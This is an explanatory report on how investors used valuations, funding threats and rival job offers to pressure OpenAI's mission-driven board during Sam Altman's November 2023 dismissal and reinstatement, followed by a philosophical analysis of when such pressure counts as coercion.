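# How investors use valuations, funding and rival companies to pressure safety-minded AI boards

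## Who holds power in a mission-driven AI company

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on outside investors for money and computing power. Yet two of the best known, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), give final authority to directors or trustees who may put safety ahead of profit. Investors usually cannot outvote these people, but they can pressure them through the value they report for their shares, the money they have yet to provide, and rival companies willing to hire the staff. The issue drew wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later.

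A mission-driven board is legally allowed or required to put a public mission, here AI safety, ahead of profit. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) use "mission guardians" to mean directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who can override investors for the sake of the mission. Such guardians are rare. Fried and Reiter know of only three firms that have combined them with investors whose interests clashed sharply with the mission from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The clothing company Patagonia also answers to a body with a mission, but it has no outside investors.

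### What a board does and who can discipline it

A corporation's board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties, which are legally enforceable duties of care and loyalty. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own governance, adds that directors often receive part of their pay in shares, and that all these mechanisms push them towards the shareholders' financial interests.

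Shareholders can also sell the company without the directors' consent. A bidder who expects to run the business more profitably offers a good price for their shares, and if enough shareholders accept, the directors lose their seats. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their account, a shareholder with a tiny stake may dislike the bidder's plans but sell anyway, since one small holding will not decide the outcome. Directors who foresee this drop their social commitments before any bidder appears.

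Founders who want to protect a mission can weaken these tools to different degrees. The milder option is to form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and a stated public purpose. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, offers this form, and Anthropic uses it. The form mainly helps protect directors from lawsuits, since the law lets them give up some profit for the stated purpose. This protection may add little, because courts already decline to second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. Shareholders still elect the board, and only they can sue it, so directors who put safety first may lose their seats. Venture investors seldom back such companies. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* cites a count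 of 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, against some 50,000 venture investments overall.

A nonprofit parent goes much further, because it has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, often choose their own successors, and can typically be sued only by one another or by the state attorney general. When a nonprofit controls a for-profit company, the company's investors cannot vote out the nonprofit's directors, and a bidder who buys every investor's stake still does not gain control. The attorney general remains a check on the directors, but acts for the public rather than for investors.

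### OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, and early supporters pledged $1 billion. Donors gave $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which legal experts, AI researchers and former employees opposed a later restructuring. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing they wanted. Altman later recalled someone saying at the time that too little would happen at a nonprofit and too much at a for-profit.

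Their compromise was OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. It could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees, while the nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI later ran the business through OpenAI Global, LLC, on the same principle. The nonprofit owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit. A separate holding company pooled the interests of employees and most investors. These interests carried a share of future profits but, as Fortune (2025) reported, no vote over management.

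OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including any decision to pay investors.

The cap limited how much each investor could receive. OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment for first-round investors, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, and according to press rumours, Microsoft's was 20 times its first $1 billion. Some critics thought these caps were too high to change anyone's behaviour. Weiss doubts the cap's effectiveness because a technology company may invest to get early access to a product or to sell more cloud computing, and the cap on profit did not limit those gains.

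Before they paid, OpenAI's investors signed agreements that the company's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. In a written warning quoted by Fried and Reiter, OpenAI also told every investor that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit was never public, but Fried and Reiter infer that the directors who ran the for-profit were obliged only to carry out the nonprofit's mission.

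Microsoft still invested in OpenAI, putting in $1 billion in 2019 and a further $10 billion under a January 2023 deal. Its total commitment was about $13 billion. Accounts differ on what it got in return. Fried and Reiter describe a 49% holding in the for-profit. In December 2023, while competition regulators were asking whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of profit distributions. *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder* (Bass and Nylen, 2023) cites people familiar with the 2023 deal, who said Microsoft would receive almost half of OpenAI's financial returns, up to a fixed cap. Microsoft had no seat on the board when the board dismissed Altman. Its licences to OpenAI's technology also excluded AGI, and the board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, as TechRepublic's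 *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. By deciding that it had, the directors could end a large part of what their biggest backer was paying for.

This structure lasted, with adjustments, until October 2025. OpenAI then turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation with conventional shares, though the nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

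Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of its directors. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this rule a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch".

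### How a startup raises money

A young company usually has little revenue and nothing a bank would lend against, so it raises money by selling shares. It sells them in rounds named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on), often to venture capital funds. These funds invest other people's money in many startups, expect most of them to fail, and count on a few enormous successes to make up for the rest. OpenAI's caps on investors' returns were therefore a strange thing to offer a venture fund, because they limited the very large gains that such funds depend on.

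Investors in a funding round normally receive preferred stock. If the company is sold for a low price, these investors take a fixed sum, usually their original investment, before founders and employees get anything. If the price is high, they convert their shares to common stock and share in the gain. The investor who leads a large round commonly gets a board seat, and investors often have vetoes over major decisions. Control therefore tends to pass from founders to investors over successive rounds, but at OpenAI and Anthropic much of it went to people charged with protecting the company's mission.

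Each round also sets a valuation, the price that the latest sale implies for the whole company. If investors pay $20 million for new shares that make up a fifth of the company, its valuation is $100 million. This figure applies the price of the shares sold to all the others, so nobody has paid $100 million for the company, and perhaps nobody would. A sale of new shares at a lower price than the previous sale is called a down round.

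Shares can also change hands without any money reaching the company. In this report, a tender offer means an organised purchase of existing shares, mostly from employees. The venture firm Thrive Capital completed one at OpenAI in February 2024, at a price that implied an $80 billion valuation, up from $29 billion the year before. By May 2026 the valuation had reached $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Employees care about these figures at least as much as investors do, because much of their pay is equity they can rarely sell.

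When a stake has no market price, investors have to estimate its value between sales. The value an investor reports is called a mark, and a cut in that value is called a markdown.

Investors rarely provide all of a company's funding up front. They wait to see how it does, and may split even a single investment into tranches, which are instalments that often depend on a condition. A company's runway is how long it can operate on the cash it has. The shorter the runway, the more it needs follow-on funding, which is new money from existing investors. It can look elsewhere, but Weiss points out that a refusal by existing investors is a bad signal to others, since existing investors know the company best. They can therefore ask for a change of strategy in exchange for more money. Weiss's example is a demand to release an unsafe product sooner.

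Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, are unusually exposed to this kind of leverage because they need so much money. In 2019, when OpenAI had about 100 employees, it wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, supercomputers and talented people. Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A in 2021, when the median round at that stage was $11 million, and $580 million in its Series B a year later, against a median of $23 million. Few funds can invest that much, so a company that loses one backer has few possible replacements.

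AI companies need computing power as well as money, and few companies can supply it in bulk. Suppliers that also invest are called strategic investors, a term that covers any investor that is also a supplier, customer or competitor of the company. A substantial part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is believed to have been credits for Microsoft's own cloud service. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to Microsoft's servers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites this remark as evidence of how much leverage Microsoft had.

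### Three moves that need no vote

OpenAI's investors had little formal power over its directors in November 2023. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Yet Bass and Nylen reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors played a key role in forcing the board to reverse the decision. During the dispute, Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the venture firms had no say in OpenAI's decisions but might pull future funding, depending on the terms of their deals. Microsoft could withhold computing power and had offered to hire the staff. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that investors had little formal say in OpenAI's governance but "a lot to say because they provide the capital".

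Investors without votes have three ways to try to influence a board that has no duty to obey them. They can lower the mark, which means reporting that their stake in the company is worth less than before. They can withhold money by refusing follow-on funding or releasing it only if the company accepts their conditions. And they can back a rival by financing a spinout (a new company founded by people who leave the existing one) or supporting a hire-away offer (another company's standing offer to employ the staff as a group).

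## The five days at OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Two of them, Altman and Greg Brockman, ran the business. Brockman was the company's president and chaired the board. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These four had a majority because three other directors had left earlier.

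Other directors had asked Sutskever to write a report on Altman's leadership. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered Sutskever's later testimony. The board relied partly on this report in deciding to act.

### Friday 17 November: the dismissal

The four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman and told him on a video call shortly before they announced it. The only reason they gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which made it harder for them to do their job. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

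Investors began organising at once to bring Altman back. One participant told the Financial Times that the effort had been in the works "since the minute" he lost his job. Altman and Brockman were also preparing an alternative, a new AI company. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a New York Times report that they spent Friday night sketching out the company and discussing which former colleagues to include. By Saturday they were pitching it to investors.

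### Saturday 18 November: the investors' campaign

Thrive Capital, OpenAI's largest investor after Microsoft, was about to lead a tender offer for up to $1 billion of shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Split evenly among some 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although former employees and other investors could sell too.

Thrive had not yet wired the money, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions, Vance, Chang and colleagues reported for Bloomberg. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people in reporting on the investors' campaign, and Thrive declined to comment, according to a version NDTV published. The message, as reported, did not specify whether Thrive would cancel the purchase, delay it or offer less. Three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the sale to fail or to go ahead at a lower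 price. By Saturday night the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back.

Other investors also pushed for Altman's return. Tiger Global was part of a group pressing the board to reverse its decision. Sequoia Capital talked to Altman about his next steps and encouraged Microsoft's executives to help bring him back. The Information based each of these claims on one unnamed source.

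Two fund investors told the Financial Times that other venture funds were committing to support Altman whether he returned to OpenAI or started a new company. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made him a similar pledge. These promises strengthened Altman's position in the talks because he could refuse the board's terms and still have backers.

By 18 November, Nadella had told Microsoft's lawyers to draw up papers for a new company that could house Altman's team, according to internal documents from a later trial described in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

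In the most aggressive plan, reported by Forbes, some investors were considering how to make the board's position "untenable" through a revolt by senior researchers and the withholding of cloud computing credits, according to The Verge's *More on the pressure for OpenAI's board to restore Sam Altman* (2023). Oreskovic adds that the plan included threats of lawsuits and depended on Microsoft's help. Forbes cited several anonymous sources and described a plan under discussion, not an ultimatum that the board had received. A cut in computing could have been fatal to OpenAI. *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) notes that Microsoft had not necessarily delivered all the money it had committed, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI could carry on without Microsoft's support.

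On Saturday The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate Altman but had then wavered, missing a 5 p.m. deadline after which many employees were expected to quit. Meanwhile Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

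### Sunday 19 November: a new chief executive and a rival offer

Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman wanted the existing directors to leave, and that Murati, Lightcap and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, were pressing them to do so. Investors were already reviewing possible replacements, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. *Microsoft Eyes Seat on OpenAI's Revamped Board* (Holmes and Clark) cited two people who said Microsoft was considering a seat on the new board or an observer role.

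The directors instead offered Altman's job to several Silicon Valley executives and gave it to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. They also approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about a deal that could have led to a merger, but he declined to discuss it. Murati, whom they were replacing after two days, texted Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", according to trial exhibits that The Verge quoted.

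Late that night Vinod Khosla, whose firm Khosla Ventures was one of OpenAI's earliest investors, wrote publicly that he was prepared to fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman. Alfred Lin of Sequoia also expressed interest in such a company. Khosla's post is better evidence than most of the weekend's reporting because he made the offer under his own name.

Just before midnight in California, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman, Brockman and unnamed "colleagues" for a new AI research group. Microsoft's shares had fallen nearly 3% after the dismissal, and the stock market was due to open in a few hours. The shares rose more than 2% on Monday, to a record.

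The announcement threatened OpenAI's other investors as well as its board. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, noted that the venture firms could not fund a new company if its founders worked at Microsoft. If the rest of the staff followed Altman there, the firms' stakes in OpenAI could become worthless, while Microsoft would still have the staff and its licences to OpenAI's existing technology.

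### Monday 20 November: the employees' letter

By Monday morning more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Eventually 745 of the 770 employees signed. The letter said Microsoft had "assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Sources cautioned that these assurances were only verbal, according to a Business Insider article reposted on the blog of plawiuk (2023), but Nadella said in a podcast that Monday that Microsoft would have a place for all AI talent. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI.

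Sutskever signed the letter, which called for his own resignation as a director, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, wrote that she understood one of the venture firms had helped to draft the letter, but she did not name the firm or say how she knew. According to a summary by Particle News, Murati said in a sworn deposition for the 2026 trial that staff, not Microsoft, had organised it. Both accounts could be true, since a venture firm could have helped word a letter that employees had started.

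Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global were still trying to get Altman back, because his move to Microsoft would leave them with little. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* cites a person who said Thrive was going ahead with the tender offer, assuming he would return. Shontell judged the sale "as good as dead" without him. Microsoft said through unnamed sources that it would accept his return if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent a repeat.

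Some venture firms were also considering a lawsuit against the directors, two people with direct knowledge told Mathews (2023) in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*. One of the two people expected several firms to share the cost, but neither could say what the investors would allege. Most of these firms had invested through a $300 million tender offer in April. The law professor Paul Weitzel said the investors would have a "weak case", according to Reuters reporting summarised in Fox Business' *OpenAI investors consider suing board after Altman's ouster*.

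Khosla again spoke more openly than the others. He told Bloomberg that D'Angelo appeared unwilling to change his position. Khosla expected a smooth return for Altman if D'Angelo changed his mind, as Sutskever had, and "a multi-month legal battle" if he didn't.

### The reported write-downs

During the crisis, Bloomberg reported that several investors were considering writing down their OpenAI stakes to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise capital. Such a write-down could simply have been an estimate of the shares' worth, given that nearly all the staff were threatening to leave. It could also have been a warning to the board. Investors are supposed to report their estimate of fair value, so the reason for a write-down matters as well as its size.

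Later accounts give better evidence that investors talked about writing their stakes down to zero than of any particular motive. A December 2023 Bloomberg article, carried by The Edge Singapore, has one sentence on the subject, which says that some investors considered it. Nover's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale* also describes the write-down as something investors were reportedly considering. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine came closer to describing a pressure tactic when he wrote, in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit*, that several investors were "noisily saying" they would write their stakes down to zero.

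None of these accounts names an investor or records an actual markdown. An investor who only wanted accurate books could have waited a few weeks, until it was clear whether OpenAI would survive. Talking about a markdown within days makes more sense as an attempt to influence the outcome, although a frightened investor might have talked to reporters without that aim.

### Tuesday 21 November: the agreement

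Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Taylor joined as chairman, along with the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft later got a non-voting observer seat on the board.

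The tender offer was immediately back on track. The Information reported that it would probably close the next month at a valuation of $86 billion, but Thrive did not complete it until February, at $80 billion. Khosla now argued that OpenAI was "the same or better off than it was last Thursday", before the board had acted, and deserved the $86 billion valuation.

Altman's return did not restore Microsoft's earlier view of OpenAI, however. In the autumn of 2023 Altman had asked Nadella for billions more, and Nadella had seemed open to it. The dismissal left Nadella "shocked and concerned", and he changed his mind, according to a New York Times report based on conversations with 19 people and summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft reconsidered OpenAI investment strategy after Altman's brief ouster*.

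### What the witnesses said in 2026

Much of this reporting came from anonymous sources, some of whom had a stake in persuading the directors that they had already lost. In spring 2026 several of the main participants testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle who was responsible for the events of 2023.

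Toner gave the most direct evidence of outside influence on the board. She testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and all the other employees "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. In her account, the offer made the employees' threat to leave together much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while Altman continued the work under a board with no comparable mission.

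Nadella described the offer as an attempt to limit the damage. He said he had feared a mass departure, which would have been very bad for both companies, and had wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees". He also wanted to keep the team away from competitors, and did not want Altman and Brockman to found a separate company or work for Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. He acknowledged that he had also wanted to protect Microsoft's investment. Toner's account and Nadella's are compatible, because an offer meant to keep the staff together could still give them a reason to defy the board.

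Nadella also helped choose the new directors. He acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some candidates and approved others, and the jury saw texts in which he and Altman discussed the board. Nadella said he proposed mostly general business leaders because he did not think safety was the problem. He thought OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep it from blowing up. As Taylor pointed out, the outgoing board legally appointed its successors, but OpenAI's largest investor was vetting the names at the time.

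Altman testified that he came back at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed him on the conditions he had set, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval, California Insider reported.

Sutskever said he reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the decision to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary". He did not withdraw his criticism of Altman, and confirmed that he had written of a consistent pattern of lying. Murati had worked for Altman's return but was also critical of him. In testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite".

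### Why the board gave way

The order of events suggests that the venture investors alone could not have forced the board to reverse the dismissal. By Sunday night, Thrive had told OpenAI that the dismissal would affect its plans, investors had been lobbying for two days, and the press had reported talk of suing the board and withholding computing. The directors still appointed Shear. They relented only after Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff and nearly all of them had threatened to accept.

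The venture firms may have mattered more through their effect on employees. The tender offer gave many employees a large and immediate financial reason to want Altman back, whether or not Thrive intended its message as a threat. The firms also helped coordinate the campaign, look for new directors and assure Altman that he would have money if he left. There is less evidence that the lawsuits and write-downs changed the result. According to press accounts of their testimony, Toner and Sutskever attributed the reversal to the danger that the staff would leave and the company would fall apart.

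The employees' revolt began without Microsoft. Senior people resigned on Friday, and others were threatening to follow on Saturday, more than a day before Nadella's announcement. Microsoft's offer then gave employees somewhere to go. An employee who quit alone risked losing a salary and valuable equity, but one who moved to Microsoft with hundreds of colleagues could expect to keep working with the same people on the same kind of project. Because the offer and the employees' letter came within hours of each other, it is impossible to tell from the timing how many would have signed without the offer. Toner's testimony is the best evidence that the offer affected the directors.

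Nobody can reliably tell how many of the 745 people who signed the letter did so because they trusted Altman. Sutskever signed it despite the report he had written. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and dozens gathered at his house on Saturday, but employees also stood to lose money in the tender offer and had good reason to fear for the company. Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

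The board's conduct made this pressure more effective. Its members had expected investors and the media to object, but they misjudged the reaction inside the company, partly because senior leaders had brought them complaints about Altman. They had no permanent successor ready, and OpenAI had three chief executives in three days. They also kept their evidence private. Murati texted Altman that the directors had walked her through their reasons, but employees complained in their letter that they had not received a clear explanation. Nadella testified that he could not get a straight answer either. Employees who might have shared the board's concerns therefore had little evidence to weigh against the prospect of losing their company.

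It is also doubtful that the dispute was about safety. One investor told the Financial Times that Altman and the board had simply argued about moving too fast. But the law firm WilmerHale, whose investigation Altman had accepted, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm completed its review under the new board and released no written report, so outsiders could not check how it had weighed the evidence.

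Toner's testimony partly matches that finding. Fortune (2026) reported that she said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The directors were not trying to stop a particular product, so their defeat is only indirect evidence of how investors would respond to a board that was. But the question of trust was partly about safety, because Toner has also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. The directors depended on such information to judge whether the company was acting safely.

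## When investor pressure becomes coercion

Investors can put heavy pressure on a board without threatening it, as Microsoft may have done when it offered to hire OpenAI's staff. Philosophers have argued for decades about when pressure becomes coercion, mostly in response to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion".

### Threats, warnings and offers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Nozick's definition. Applied to an investor who wants to stop a board from dismissing the chief executive, it has six conditions:

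1. The investor aims to keep the board from dismissing the chief executive.
2. The investor communicates a claim to the board.
3. According to the claim, the investor will respond to a dismissal in a way that makes it less attractive to the board than keeping the chief executive.
4. The board finds the claim credible.
5. The board does not dismiss the chief executive.
6. Part of its reason is to make the investor's response less likely.

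If coercion requires the target to give in because of the threat, a board that defies the investor, or gives way for some unrelated reason, has faced only attempted coercion. Venture firms could therefore have threatened OpenAI's directors in November 2023 without coercing them. Some philosophers object that whether coercion occurred may then depend on the target's mood that day, so they judge it by what the person applying the pressure does.

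Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. A university ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), describes his example of an employer who tells workers that the business will close if they vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to deter the vote, and a warning if the employer would close after such a vote anyway and just wants the workers to know. An employer who really would close, but says so partly to sway the vote, is harder to classify. Nozick's reasoning suggests that this is still a warning, because the wish to influence the workers explains the announcement and not the closure. Critics doubt that the distinction holds when someone makes an announcement to change behaviour.

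An offer gives the target something extra for agreeing and takes nothing away for refusing. Hard bargaining is making an offer on steep terms. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* gives the example of a collector who desperately wants someone's first edition of *On Liberty*. The owner can charge a high price without coercing the collector.

### The baseline problem

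A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than the baseline, the situation against which one measures the proposal. You can't tell from its wording whether it is a threat or an offer, because "we will invest if you reinstate him" means much the same as "we won't invest unless you reinstate him". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "your money or your life" is robbery when a mugger says it, but could be a life-saving offer from a drug company.

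Nozick describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagines a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the slave. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the target would prefer.

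They also diverge when an investor who has funded every previous round demands the chief executive's return before investing again. The company expected the money, but the investor never promised it. Nozick discusses a drug dealer who tells a regular customer to beat someone up in return for the usual supply, and he finds both a threat and an offer in the proposal. The handout's author is unconvinced, because a shop that raises the price of bread after a year makes its customers a worse offer but does not threaten them.

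Under the firmer test in Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987), a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than they ought to be, which usually means that the other party would violate their rights. The threat is coercive if the target also has no reasonable choice but to give in. *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* stresses that these requirements are separate, so a proposal is not wrongful just because it is very hard to refuse.

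On Wertheimer's test, an investor coerces a board by threatening to leave the company worse off than it has a right to be, when the board has no reasonable choice but to give in. An investor makes such a threat if it says it will break a promise to pay or report a valuation it does not believe, but not if it declines to provide money it does not owe. This test suits corporate disputes better than Nozick's because contracts and legal duties record much of what investors owe, while expectations are easy to invent afterwards. Courts have their own tests of coercion.

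### Four cases

If a board dismisses its chief executive, several senior researchers resign, and an investor lowers its valuation of the company because it thinks the shares are worth less, the investor is not coercing the board. The lower valuation may alarm employees and make it harder to raise money, but the company has no right to a flattering one. If the investor tells the directors beforehand that it expects to lower the valuation, that is a warning, provided that it would make the same cut whether or not doing so influenced them.

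**A markdown announced to frighten staff.** The number and the publicity need separate judgments. An investor who threatens to report a figure it does not believe is threatening to do something wrong, and if the staff would leave as a result, the board may have no reasonable choice but to give in. If the investor publishes the false figure without making a demand, it deceives people but has not put a proposal to the board. An honest figure that the investor announces loudly to start a panic is harder to classify. On Nozick's approach, the publicity could be the basis of a threat, since the investor chooses it to worsen the consequences of the board's decision. Under Wertheimer's test, the publicity would have to break some duty, such as a promise of confidentiality.

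An investor's refusal to invest again is hard bargaining at most on Wertheimer's test, even if the company will soon run out of cash. Joan McGregor focuses on bargaining power. She holds that a party coerces when it takes advantage of someone who depends on it and whom it can expose to serious harm. A company with a short runway and no other backers could fit that description. David Zimmerman asks why the weaker party has no alternative. In his example, an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone there from building a boat. The venture equivalent would be an investor who uses a blocking right to veto a share sale to others, then offers its own money on harsh terms. Zimmerman's argument is persuasive for that case, although the coercion lies more in the veto than in the offer. McGregor's account would count many ordinary refusals to fund a struggling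 startup as coercion as soon as the investor asked for something in return for funding.

The investor says it will invest if the board reinstates the chief executive, and will otherwise fund the chief executive's competing company. *Coercive Offers* describes the philosopher Hillel Steiner's way of classifying such proposals, which compares the target's position with what it would have been without the proposal. An offer leaves the target better off if it complies and unaffected if it refuses. A threat leaves it worse off either way, but more so if it refuses. A "throffer" combines the two, leaving the target better off if it complies and worse off if it refuses. The investor's proposal is a throffer if the directors would gladly trade the dismissal for the money, and a threat if they wish the investor had never made it. The paper rejects Steiner's scheme as a complete definition because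 a genuine offer can be unwanted.

*Coercive Wage Offers* cites theorists who hold that the coercive power of a "throffer", a proposal that combines a threat with an offer, depends mainly on the threat. Here the investor threatens to finance a competitor, and a company normally has no right to be free of competition. On Wertheimer's test, therefore, the proposal is not coercive, even if it leaves the board with no real choice, unless a contract or legal duty forbids the investor from financing the competitor. Nozick would probably call it a threat, since the directors would prefer a baseline without the new competitor.

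Threatening to do something may be illegal even if an investor could lawfully do it. *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, by Robinson, Cahill and Bartels, discusses how blackmail criminalizes threats to do things that would often be legal in themselves. Scholars still disagree about why blackmail should be a crime.

Wertheimer's test also misses pressure that can defeat the purpose of a mission-driven board without being wrongful. *How Payment For Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019) distinguishes coercion that makes an agreement invalid from coercion as subjection to someone else's will. An investor who finances a rival may violate nobody's rights and still end up deciding who runs the board's company, a decision that mission-driven boards exist to keep away from investors.

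### When a threat is credible

Carrying out a threat usually harms the person who made it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, saw this as the threatener's basic problem, because it gives the victim reason to doubt the threat. Investors face this problem too, since damaging a company lowers the value of their own shares in it.

A simple model shows when a board should take the threat seriously. Let *p* be the probability, in the board's estimate, that the investor carries out the threat, and *L* the value the company would lose. Let *M* be the mission value of the board's decision, measured as the largest loss the directors would accept to keep it. The board yields if:

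p × L > M

An investor who owns a fraction *s* of the company bears s × L of the loss. Its outside option, *O*, is what it would gain by carrying out the threat, chiefly by putting its money to better use elsewhere. It carries out the threat only if:

O > s × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that an investor holds 5% of a company worth $80 billion, a stake of $4 billion. The investor threatens to withhold new funding unless the board reinstates the chief executive. Other investors would read the refusal as a bad sign, and the company would lose a fifth of its value, or $16 billion. The investor would bear $0.8 billion of that loss. The directors would accept a loss of up to $5 billion rather than reinstate the chief executive.

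Without a rival to invest in, the investor could earn only $0.2 billion more by putting the new money elsewhere, so refusing would cost it four times what it gained. The directors allow a 5% chance that it will refuse anyway, out of anger or miscalculation. Now suppose the departing chief executive starts a rival, and the investor expects to gain $1.5 billion by backing it. Refusing would then be profitable, so the directors raise their estimate of the chance of refusal to 80%.

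| Invented figures | Without a rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the company (L) | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Loss on the investor's stake (s × L) | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Investor's outside option (O) | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Probability of refusal, in the board's estimate (p) | 5% | 80% |
| Board's expected loss (p × L) | $0.8 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Mission value of the decision (M) | $5 billion | $5 billion |
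| Result | Board keeps its decision | Board yields |

The investor makes the same demand in both columns, and carrying out the threat would harm the company equally. The rival changes the result by making the threat believable.

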